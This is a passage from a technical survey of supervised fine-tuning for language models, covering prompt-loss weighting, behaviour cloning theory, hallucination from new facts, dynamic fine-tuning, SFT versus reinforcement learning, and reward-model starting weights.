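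Doubling a win rate of 4.42% also leaves a poor model. The masked model trained on LIMA, with fewer than a tenth as many examples, won 33% of its comparisons, and Meta's Llama 2 chat model won 79%. If a model does badly on chat after training on 8-token answers, adding longer demonstrations would help far more than changing the loss.

The results on the 18 tasks are more consistent, with improvements of 0.5 to 2.5 points on all seven datasets. Most of this improvement reflects a smaller decline from the base model rather than new ability, since masked training always lowered the mean from the base model's 49.32, and only the unmasked LIMA model ended up above it. Part of the benefit also depends on how the examples were chosen. When Shi and colleagues replaced the selected examples with random ones from the same sources, the improvement for the two Dolly datasets and Alpaca shrank from more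 than 2 points to less than 1, mainly because masked training worked better with the random examples.

### Less overfitting, and the limits of the explanation

Shi and colleagues also attribute the gains to less overfitting, and some of their evidence doesn't depend on a judge model. They trained one model on LIMA with the prompt in the loss and another without it, then compared the two models' losses on the demonstrations alone. The model trained with the prompt in the loss had a higher loss on the training examples (1.45 against 1.37) but a lower loss on new examples from Tülu 2 (1.17 against 1.32). On LIMA and the other six datasets, models trained this way also produced outputs for training prompts that overlapped less with the training demonstrations.

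On LIMA, though, this better generalisation didn't raise the win rate on AlpacaEval. As with InstructGPT, a lower loss on new demonstrations doesn't guarantee answers that users prefer, although it is good evidence of less overfitting.

Shi and colleagues tried two other ways to limit overfitting. With LIMA as the training data, a full-strength KL penalty towards the base model kept the task mean at 49.26 but cut the score on the harder AlpacaEval 2.0 from 2.58 to 0.06, so the model barely learned to answer. At a tenth or a hundredth of that strength, the model learned to answer, but the task mean was no better than without the penalty. They tested no strengths in between. NEFTune, which adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the input tokens, worked better. It raised the AlpacaEval score after training on Alpagasus Dolly 9k to 31.61, slightly above the 30.77 from including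 the prompt in the loss.

NEFTune adds noise but gives the model no new text to predict, so its success suggests that the prompts' content isn't always what matters. On Alpagasus Alpaca 5k, the score was 21.37 with NEFTune alone, 19.52 with the loss on the prompt alone, and 32.07 with both, so the two methods may not do exactly the same thing.

The judges are another concern, because models that grade answers tend to prefer long ones. In Huerta-Enochian and Ko's study, answers generally got longer as $w$ rose. They point out that scores rose more steadily than lengths, and that their judge, Mixtral, prefers long answers less strongly than AlpacaEval's default judge does (0.63 against 0.75). This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Mixtral also agreed with human evaluators only 64.9% of the time.

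Shi and colleagues used the default judge but found that a loss on the prompt didn't consistently lengthen answers. They checked datasets including Less Tydiqa, where the win rate nearly doubled, but not Less MMLU Chat, where it rose the most in relative terms and where 8-token demonstrations make very short answers likely. Length could therefore still account for part of the best-known result. Shi and colleagues say they offer their method only as guidance for cases with little training data, not as a replacement for current practice.

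### Separate weights for prompts and demonstrations

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, make the stronger claim that the usual masked loss is rarely the best choice. Their method, weighted instruction tuning, gives the prompt and the demonstration separate weights in the loss, each with six possible values from 0 to 1. They trained five base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on each of three datasets, using all 35 pairs of weights in which at least one is above 0. They then averaged the scores of each of the 525 resulting models over five benchmarks.

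The best pair of weights beat the usual pair, 0 for the prompt and 1 for the demonstration, in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, raising the score by 6.55% on average. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend a prompt weight of 0 to 0.5 and a demonstration weight of 0.5 to 1. Their largest gain was for Mistral 7B on the cleaned Alpaca data, where weights of 0.6 and 0.4 raised the average score from 53.24 to 64.02.

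But they chose the best of 35 models using the same benchmarks they then report. If all 35 pairs were equally good and the winner were random, the usual pair would have a $(34/35)^{15}$ chance, or about 65%, of not coming first in any of the 15 combinations. So the fact that it never came first is no evidence against it.

Chatterjee and colleagues also looked at each benchmark separately, which gives 75 comparisons, and found that the best prompt weight was above zero in 43 of them. They take this as a strong sign that masking is suboptimal. But 30 of the 35 pairs have a nonzero prompt weight, so chance alone would give about 64. Their counts can be rearranged as follows:

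| Prompt weight | Pairs tried | Times best, out of 75 | Times best per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 32 | 6.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 18 | 29 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 or 1 | 12 | 14 | 1.2 |

By this measure, full masking did much better than any other prompt weight. The five pairs in the first row differ only by a constant factor on the loss, which an optimiser like AdamW would mostly cancel, so they are five runs of nearly the same training.

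For Mistral 7B on the Tülu 2 data, the best pair had a prompt weight of 0, so its gain of 1.57% can't have come from training on the prompt. Six of the 15 reported gains are no larger than that. *PriFT* (2026), a paper on weighting demonstration tokens, reports three runs of ordinary SFT on a mathematics model, with a mean score of 23.28 and a standard deviation of 0.36, or 1.5% of the mean. With that much variation, the best of 35 equally good runs would on average score about two standard deviations, or around 3%, above the mean by luck alone.

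Luck is a less likely explanation for the six gains above 10%, which supply almost 90% of the reported average. But these gains are spread oddly across models. Llama 3.2 1B gained more than 10% on two datasets and Llama 3 8B on all three, while Llama 3.2 3B never gained more than 1.6%. Chatterjee and colleagues used one learning rate for each model, so they had 35 settings to choose from for the weighted loss and only one for the masked loss. The masked model may have trained badly at that learning rate in some combinations of model and dataset. *PriFT* repeated its comparison with token weights rescaled to average 1, to rule out an effect of the learning rate, but Chatterjee and colleagues report no such check.

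All 525 models then went through a further stage of direct preference optimisation, which gives a fairer estimate. With the best weights chosen again after this stage, the average gain was 8.01%, but almost half of it came from two combinations, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on LIMA, in which the extra training had lowered the masked model's score. With the weights that had been best before this stage, the gain was 2.44%. This figure is more informative because the weights were fixed before the extra training.

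Chatterjee and colleagues also tested robustness, using 5,000 prompts from the Alpaca data with misspellings, rewordings and format changes that kept the meaning. In 14 of the 15 combinations, some other pair of weights made the model less sensitive to these changes than the usual pair did. Lower demonstration weights consistently reduced sensitivity, but a model that learns less from the demonstrations may also respond less to what the user wants. They therefore recommend a moderate demonstration weight to balance robustness and benchmark scores.

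### What happens to the prompt's own probability

Magpie left open how masking changes a model's ability to predict prompts. Chatterjee and colleagues partly answered this by comparing log-probabilities. After masked training on the Tülu 2 data, the models gave the prompts a lower probability than their base models did, because the shared weights had changed. After training with the best weighted loss, the Llama and Gemma models predicted the prompts better than their base models did.

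The researchers suspect that a model that predicts prompts less well also understands instructions less well. This is possible, but they measured the probabilities only on training examples, so the improvement with the weighted loss may be partly memorisation. The probabilities of the demonstrations hardly changed with either loss, except for Mistral, so this comparison can't show that a model that predicts prompts better also answers better.

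Training on prompts alone, with a demonstration weight of 0, had a surprisingly large effect. The Tülu 2 data improved the models on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. The two smaller datasets improved them mainly on IFEval, which checks whether an answer follows instructions such as a length limit. The advantage of a low demonstration weight was also clearest on IFEval, where the best value was below 0.4 in 9 of 15 combinations.

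Chatterjee and colleagues found that the best prompt weight tended to be higher on datasets with longer demonstrations relative to their prompts, the opposite of what the 2024 studies suggest. The rank correlation was 0.50 across three datasets. Half of all possible orderings of three points give 0.50 or more, so this is weak evidence against the earlier results.

### Predicting the prompt in a diffusion model

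iLLaDA, the 8-billion-parameter diffusion model described in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, is a larger example of training on prompts. Its developers join the pairs into one long text, with an end marker after each demonstration, and cut it into sequences of 8,192 tokens. For each sequence, the program draws a number $t$ between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability $t$, and multiplies the loss on the hidden tokens by $1/t$. On average, each token therefore counts $t \times 1/t = 1$ time, whether it belongs to a prompt or a demonstration. This corresponds to a prompt loss weight of 1.

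Hiding prompt tokens also means that the model fills in the answer with part of the question missing, about half of it when $t$ is 0.5. A left-to-right model with $w = 1$ still has the whole question as input when it predicts the answer, so results from one kind of model may not carry over to the other.

iLLaDA scored 65.9 on HumanEval, a test of programming, while its predecessor LLaDA, which never had to predict prompts in SFT, scored 49.4. Most of that lead was there before SFT, since the two base models scored 50.0 and 35.4. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the lead grew from 7.0 points to 14.5 during SFT, but iLLaDA's developers also trained for 12 passes over 25 billion tokens, and scores generally rose with more passes. They didn't train a version with visible prompts for comparison. They chose their format partly because it suits answers of variable length, and they make no claim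 that predicting prompts improves the answers.

Hiding prompt tokens during training has a clearer benefit when a developer wants the model to fill in missing parts of a prompt. *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that a diffusion model could in principle do this from the answer, but SFT that always shows the prompt never trains it to. Other recent work, including *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Language Models with Context Selection and Target Weighting* (2026), still leaves prompts visible.

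### Which datasets might benefit

The evidence for including the prompt in the loss is strongest when a dataset has few demonstration tokens. Models trained this way had lower loss on new demonstrations and copied training answers less, and these results don't depend on a judge's preference for long answers. It is less clear how much of the benefit would remain against a well-tuned masked baseline, because each of the three studies kept its learning rate fixed while varying the loss. None of them reports repeated runs with different seeds for its main comparison.

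The three studies also used models that are now old, including Llama 1 to 3.2, OPT, Mistral 7B and the first two generations of Gemma. Overfitting to a small number of demonstration tokens should be much less of a problem with current datasets of millions of examples, so the results give developers of large chat models little reason to stop masking the prompt. None of the studies tested agents' conversations, where tool output can make up much of the text.

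Masking the prompt remains common in 2026. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) goes further than usual by shortening the prompts and putting the loss on only some of the demonstration tokens. *MathShikkha* (2026) compares short answers with written-out reasoning in Bangla mathematics, and masks the prompt in both versions so that a difference in the loss can't distort the comparison. The short-answer version has far fewer tokens in its loss, so a loss on the prompt might help it more.

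A new test would be most useful for classification. In one experiment in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026), masking leaves only about two tokens per example in the loss, the label and the end marker. A developer with such a dataset could reasonably try prompt loss weights of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, with several seeds and a tuned learning rate for each, and then score the chosen setting on examples not used to choose it.

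## What imitating demonstrations can and cannot teach

The loss on the demonstration trains the model to imitate whoever wrote it, whatever weight a developer gives the prompt. Robotics researchers call this method behaviour cloning, and much of the theory about its limits comes from their field.

### Matching the demonstrators

Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen demonstrator, human or model, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Averaged over demonstrators, the loss is

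$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

As in context distillation, training can't change the entropy term, which here reflects how much the demonstrators differ from each other. Minimising the SFT loss therefore minimises the KL divergence from the demonstrators' distribution to the model's, so the best model gives each answer exactly as often as the demonstrators do.

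Suppose a prompt asks for the source of a claim. Of the demonstrators, 80% cite a real paper and 20% make one up. Three possible models then have these average losses:

| Probability of a real paper | Probability of an invented one | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite |

The more honest models have higher losses. The loss is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to an answer that the demonstrators give, so the model has to cover every style in the data, good or bad. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) calls this "mode-covering" and contrasts it with reinforcement learning, which corresponds to the KL divergence in the other direction. That divergence is averaged over the model's own answers, and a model that never invents a paper would have a divergence of only 0.22 from these demonstrators.

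A developer can recover some of the honesty when the model is in use by sampling at a lower temperature. For a choice between two tokens, a temperature of 0.5 would square the two probabilities and rescale them, which raises the probability of the real paper from 0.80 to 0.94. This only helps where the good answer is already the more common one. If most demonstrators invented papers, a lower temperature would make the model invent them more often.

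The loss also never marks a token as wrong. Each step raises the scores of the demonstration's tokens, even those of an invented citation, and lowers the score of each alternative according to its probability, whether or not it is correct. Suppose the demonstration's next token is "Shakespeare", and the model gives "William" a probability of 0.30 and "Marlowe" 0.02. The gradient lowers the score of "William" much more, though only "Marlowe" is wrong.

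Most datasets have only one demonstration per prompt, so they seldom contain the 80:20 split. *InfoSFT* (2026) points out that a correct answer may be rare among experts when many answers are valid. Pushing the probability of each demonstrated answer towards 1 can then fit the model to the individual sample rather than to the experts as a group.

### Errors that build up over a long answer

With teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens during training, but in use it predicts from tokens it generated itself. After one unusual token, it is continuing a text that no demonstrator wrote. Its predictions may be worse there, which makes another unusual token more likely.

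Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for programs that learn to act by imitating an expert, such as a program that drives in a racing game. They showed that errors compound and that the bound on the resulting performance loss grows with the square of the number of steps.

For a simple illustration, suppose a model has a 1% chance of departing from the demonstrator at each step. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one departure is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. In the worst case the model never recovers and every later step is wrong too. It then gets about 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average. Over 10 steps, it gets only 0.53 wrong, so an answer ten times as long has about 70 times as many wrong steps. In general, with a chance $\varepsilon$ of departing at each of $T$ steps, a departure at step $t$ spoils the $T - t + 1$ steps from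 there on, which gives

$$\text{expected wrong steps} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon\, T(T+1)}{2}$$

A model that recovered immediately from each mistake would get only one step in 100 wrong. Recovery is often easy in text. An answer that starts with "William" instead of "Shakespeare" departs from the demonstration but can still be correct. An agent that has deleted the wrong file is closer to the worst case.

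Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train over several rounds of interaction, in which the learner gradually takes over from the expert. The expert must stay available during training, whereas an SFT dataset is finished before training starts.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that training with the log loss can avoid the growth with length. Let $H$ be the number of steps, $n$ the number of demonstrations, $R$ the highest total reward for one answer, and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the network could represent. Up to constants, the classical bound on how far the model's reward falls short of the expert's and the new bound are

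$$\frac{R\,H \log|\Pi|}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{R \log|\Pi|}{n}$$

The factor $H$ no longer appears. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then $R = H$, and the shortfall grows linearly with the length rather than quadratically.

The proof compares whole answers instead of single steps. Until the model first departs from the expert, their texts are identical, so the chance that it ever departs is the same whether it reads its own tokens or the expert's. Log-loss training is maximum likelihood on whole answers, so it directly limits that chance. The calculation above kept the error rate at 1% per step for answers of any length, but longer demonstrations also give the model more to learn from. If training reduces the chance of any departure in a 100-step answer to 5%, the error rate is only about 0.05% per step.

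The result assumes that the network can represent the expert exactly and that it shares its weights across steps, as language models do, because otherwise $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $H$. The bound above also assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, which is not true of a pool of contractors. When the expert's actions vary, Foster and colleagues prove that with rewards at every step the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. If the total reward stays bounded, as with a single grade for the whole answer, the number still does not depend on the length.

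Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, longer runs didn't noticeably increase the shortfall. In their one language task, where a model has to close a series of open brackets in the right order, the shortfall did grow with length. They attribute this to the task, because longer bracket sequences need a more complex network. Many of the long answers people want from a language model probably need one too. The theorem therefore shows that length alone need not be a problem, but it doesn't guarantee that long answers will be reliable.

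### Demonstrating facts the model does not know

The contractors who write demonstrations know things that the model doesn't. Schulman and others suggested that training on their answers could teach a model to make up facts. If a demonstration names the founder of an obscure company and the base model has never seen that name, the model can't learn to recall it. It may instead learn to give a plausible name whether or not it knows the right one.

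Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested a related prediction in a controlled experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked Google's PaLM 2-S base model short factual questions generated from Wikidata, repeating each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They classified a fact as highly known if the most likely answer was always right, maybe known if it was sometimes right, weakly known if only a random sample was ever right, and unknown if no answer was ever right. Unknown facts made up 36% of the total.

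They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on new questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for datasets built from a single category and for a natural mixture, both at the best point in training (after 5 to 10 passes over the data) and after 50 passes.

| Facts in the training data | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, best point | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
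|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and the unknown facts did little harm until it had learned them. At the best point in training, removing the unknown facts from a mixed dataset hardly changed the results. After 50 passes over the data, a model trained only on unknown facts gave wrong answers to almost half of the questions that the base model had always answered correctly. In a linear fit by Gekhman and colleagues, learning the unknown half of a half-and-half dataset lowers accuracy by about 4 points.

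Fifty passes is far more than most developers make, and the natural mixture lost less than 2 points. The test also measured only whether answers were right, so it could not distinguish a model that forgets facts from one that has learned to make things up.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these explanations apart. They first repeated the effect with open Qwen and Llama models. In their main example, accuracy on known facts that were not in the training data fell by about 15 points from its peak, but it stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts.

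Next, they taught a model which countries invented places belong to. Some places had names like real cities, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. If the harm came from learning to answer without knowing, both kinds should do equal damage, and if the model were running out of capacity to store facts, the number of new facts should matter most. With a million new facts, the city-like names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the identifiers lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 facts and names that mixed the two kinds, the damage rose steadily with the similarity between the model's internal states for the new names and those for real cities.

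Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the new facts interfere with similar old ones. Each training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the model's internal states for the two names. This convincingly explains why models lose facts, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that they learn to invent them, because the test questions covered only facts the model had known. The same pattern could appear if a model learned to guess only for the kind of names it was trained to guess for. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work that supports the idea of learned invention more directly, in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions the way their training data had answered unfamiliar ones.

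The interference can mostly be avoided. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and added a KL penalty for departing from that copy's predictions. The model still learned almost all the new facts, and accuracy on the old ones fell by only about 2 points. Training only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones.

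On 15,000 examples from the Alpaca data, where most demonstrations aren't about isolated facts, ordinary SFT lowered factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak, and the penalty reduced that drop to 1.7 points without making the answers worse. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) also reproduces the effect of unknown facts on open-domain instruction data, and compares ways of limiting demonstrations to facts the model has already learned. This is hard to do when writing the data, because base models differ in which facts they have learned.

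### SFT written as a policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, the standard update follows the policy gradient, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[r(y)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x)]$. The model samples an answer $y$, and the reward $r(y)$ determines how strongly to raise its probability. The SFT gradient for a demonstration $y^*$ involves no sampling, but multiplying and dividing by $p(y \mid x)$ puts it in the same form:

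$$\nabla \log p(y^* \mid x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{p(y \mid x)}\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[r(y)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x)\big]$$

$$r(y) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{p(y^* \mid x)}$$

On average, SFT makes the same update as reinforcement learning with a reward of $1/p$ for an exact copy of the demonstration and 0 for anything else, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the demonstration. A correct paraphrase therefore gets a reward of 0, the same as nonsense. The reward for an exact copy is 100 if $p$ is 0.01, and 2 if $p$ is 0.5.

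The identity is exact, but the reward is odd because it changes with the policy. The model would get a reward of $1/p$ with probability $p$, so its expected reward is always 1, however good the model is. The two gradients agree only if the reward is held fixed at its current value during each step.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, blame the factor $1/p$ for SFT's poor generalisation. They argue that it makes the gradient excessively large when the model finds the demonstration improbable, so training overfits to rare answers. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning, cancels the factor by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability, which the program treats as a constant:

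$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of demonstration token $t$, and $\mathrm{sg}$ means that no gradient flows through the weight. This loss has the same gradient as $-\sum_t p_t$, so the method maximises the probabilities of the tokens instead of their logarithms. The push on a demonstrated token's score changes from $1 - p_t$ to $p_t(1 - p_t)$. It drops from 0.99 to 0.0099 for a token with a probability of 0.01, but hardly changes for one with a probability of 0.99. Dynamic fine-tuning therefore pushes hardest on tokens with a probability of 0.5, and very little on the least probable tokens, where ordinary SFT pushes hardest.

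Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions. On five benchmarks, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.9 to 18.0 with SFT and to 31.6 with dynamic fine-tuning. The average for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.0 to 6.3 with SFT and to 11.0 with dynamic fine-tuning. SFT lowered the HumanEval score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model, from 62.2 to 54.9, while dynamic fine-tuning raised it to 67.7.

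### Objections to dynamic fine-tuning

The identity doesn't explain well why changing one line of code produces such large gains. It concerns whole answers, so it implies weighting each demonstration by the probability of its whole answer. Wu and colleagues tried this, but only the version that weights single tokens worked. With whole-answer weighting, the average score was 15.8, slightly below the untrained model's. They attribute this to the tiny probabilities of whole answers, which leave almost nothing to learn from.

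The supposed instability is also doubtful. A reward of 100 would make training erratic if it came only when the model happened to sample the demonstrated token, but SFT doesn't sample from the model. The demonstration always supplies the token, and the gradient on that token's logit can't exceed 1 in magnitude.

*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a different account of dynamic fine-tuning, proving that it keeps sharpening the model's distribution until all the probability is on the most common token in the data. In the Hamlet example, where 70% of demonstrations begin with "Shakespeare" and 30% with "William", SFT learns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Dynamic fine-tuning instead maximises $0.7p + 0.3(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability of "Shakespeare", and this is largest at $p = 1$. The model therefore stops giving the less common answer, which helps if that answer is bad but does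 harm if it is a useful alternative.

Sharpening may account for part of the gains in mathematics. Wu and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1, where a model with widely spread probabilities often picks an unlikely token and spoils a long solution. Lowering the temperature would also help the ordinary SFT model, without further training, so comparing the models at their best temperatures would be more informative.

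How well dynamic fine-tuning works also depends on what the base model has already learned. On the factual questions in Natural Questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while dynamic fine-tuning lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues explain that weighting tokens by the model's own confidence reinforces its existing predictions, and they recommend ordinary SFT for new facts. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) analyzes such losses by the base model's ability. At the weak end of its scale, the model gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, so weights based on probability can't distinguish reliable tokens from unreliable ones.

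Later methods are meant to keep the benefit without the collapse. *PriFT* describes several, including one that adds a KL penalty to hold the model near its pretrained version and one that gives more weight to tokens where the model's predictions are uncertain.

### Generalisation to changed rules

The best-known comparison of the two kinds of training is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then changed the rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions during training, but had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rules. The table shows accuracy under the changed rules.

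| Task | Before | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Reinforcement learning improved all four scores, while SFT lowered them. But the reinforcement learning runs started from a model that had already had some SFT, and Chu and colleagues found that the model needed this earlier training to produce answers in a stable format.

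The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is too large to be a loss of spatial ability, since random guessing among a handful of directions would do better. The model was probably still answering with compass directions. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) traces much of SFT's apparent failure to models giving the kind of answer they were trained on after the instructions have changed. When every training prompt contains the same instructions, a model can lower its loss without using them, so it never learns that the answer depends on them. SFT models trained on varied instructions did follow new variants. Adding written-out reasoning to the demonstrations helped with harder versions of the tasks. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's benchmarks.

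That doesn't fully explain Chu and colleagues' result, because their reinforcement learning runs also used a single rule, yet the model kept its ability to follow another. It does show that their title is too strong. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) finds that SFT reaches similar mathematical ability when both methods train on the same number of questions. In its simplified theory, reinforcement learning generalises to any new mixture of problems, while SFT does so only for solution methods that are common enough in the demonstrations. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close the gap by filtering the training data. It also cites earlier work which found that small models trained on a stronger model's answers can reason better than models trained by reinforcement learning.

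### Forgetting old skills

A model can learn a new task and get worse at others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets under SFT and under reinforcement learning when both teach it the new task equally well. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most of all when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop on the benchmarks. The reinforcement learning runs had no explicit KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain the difference.

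The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence small because it only strengthens answers the model already gives.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.4, another correct answer with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. The closest policy that is always right gives the two correct answers with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and its KL divergence from the original is 0.69. If all the demonstrations contain the second answer, SFT moves the model to a policy that always gives that answer. This policy is also always right, but its divergence from the original is 2.30.

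Shenfeld and colleagues checked that forgetting depends on the training data rather than the loss. In the image experiment, they calculated the correct labels that stay closest to the original model, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning caused about as little forgetting as the reinforcement learning itself. They also tested whether SFT forgets more because it never directly lowers the probability of wrong answers. A version of reinforcement learning that doesn't do this either also stayed close to the original model, so the difference seems to come from sampling the model's own answers.

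This is somewhat surprising, because one might expect a loss that covers every style to preserve old behaviour better. *Retaining by Doing* examines this with simple bell curves in place of a language model. In this setting, SFT can forget less when the original policy has a single peak, but reinforcement learning forgets less when the policy has several, which is probably closer to a real model.

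How much a model forgets during SFT therefore depends on who wrote the demonstrations. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned two smaller models on answers from Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B-IT, from a different family, forgot much more broadly than Qwen3-14B-Base, whose own answers were presumably more like Qwen3-32B's. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions outside the training task, the fine-tuned Qwen model beat the models trained by reinforcement learning.

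## What the SFT model gives to reward modelling

A reward model learns to compare answers to the same prompt from people's judgements of which answer is better. SFT involves no such comparisons, but in the InstructGPT recipe it contributes to reward modelling in three ways. The SFT model can supply the reward model's starting weights, it generates most of the answers that people compare, and the demonstrations set the zero point of the reward scores.

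### One score instead of a token prediction

Developers build a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that outputs a single number. They usually read that number at the last token, because the attention mask lets only that position attend to the whole answer.

The new layer starts with random weights. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used a forerunner of the InstructGPT method to train models to summarise Reddit posts. It found that the random start and the order of the data both affected the results, so it trained each reward model with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the best.

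Each training example is a prompt $x$ with an answer $y_w$ that a labeler preferred and another answer $y_l$. If $r$ is the reward model's score, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

The sigmoid function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that people prefer the first answer. If the preferred answer scores 1.5 and the other 0.5, the difference is 1, the probability is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the labeler had preferred the lower-scoring answer, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31.

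The reward model's loss is the same cross-entropy as in SFT, computed over the two answers instead of the vocabulary. The gradient again equals the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot target, so in the first case training pushes the preferred answer's score up with a strength of 0.27 and the other's down by the same amount. Unlike the SFT loss, this loss pushes an answer down because somebody judged it worse.

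### Why a model that writes answers might judge them well

Writing a good answer and recognising one require much of the same knowledge. To predict the next word of a correct answer, the network must carry information in its internal states about what the user asked and which facts fit. The new layer only has to learn to combine this information to match people's preferences, which takes far fewer comparisons than training a network from scratch.

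But the SFT model's probabilities are a poor measure of quality. Stiennon and colleagues checked how often people preferred the summary to which their supervised model gave a higher probability. For pairs of summaries from policies trained on human feedback, this was at most half of the time, no better than chance, and larger supervised models weren't reliably better. The reward models agreed with people 62% of the time. The network therefore needs training on comparisons before it can use what it has learned to judge quality.

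The resulting judgements depend on content. When labelers made small edits to improve a summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher in 97.2% of cases. The model was also biased towards longer summaries. When the improved version was shorter, the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

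These results show that a language model can become a good judge, but a base model already has much of the same knowledge from pretraining. To find out what SFT adds, one has to train reward models from different starting weights.

### The starting weights in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues give two different accounts of where InstructGPT's reward model came from. In the main text, they write that they started from the SFT model with its final layer removed. In an appendix, they write that the final reward model started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets, such as reading comprehension and multiple-choice questions. They chose this model "mostly for historical reasons" and got similar results when they started from GPT-3 itself or from an SFT model.

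The main text probably describes the general method, and the appendix the particular model Ouyang and colleagues used. Either way, InstructGPT is not evidence that the SFT weights matter, although later work cites it for the practice of using them. Ouyang and colleagues don't give figures for the comparison, so the results they call "similar" could differ slightly.

Two studies give figures comparing several models descended from Llama 3.1 8B, including the Tulu 3 model after each stage of its training. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) tested reward models on RewardBench, where they have to pick the better of two answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) introduced a harder test, where reward models mostly have to pick the one good answer among four.

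| Starting weights | Ahrabian and colleagues, RewardBench | Malik and colleagues, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 after direct preference optimisation | 81.6 | 68.7 |
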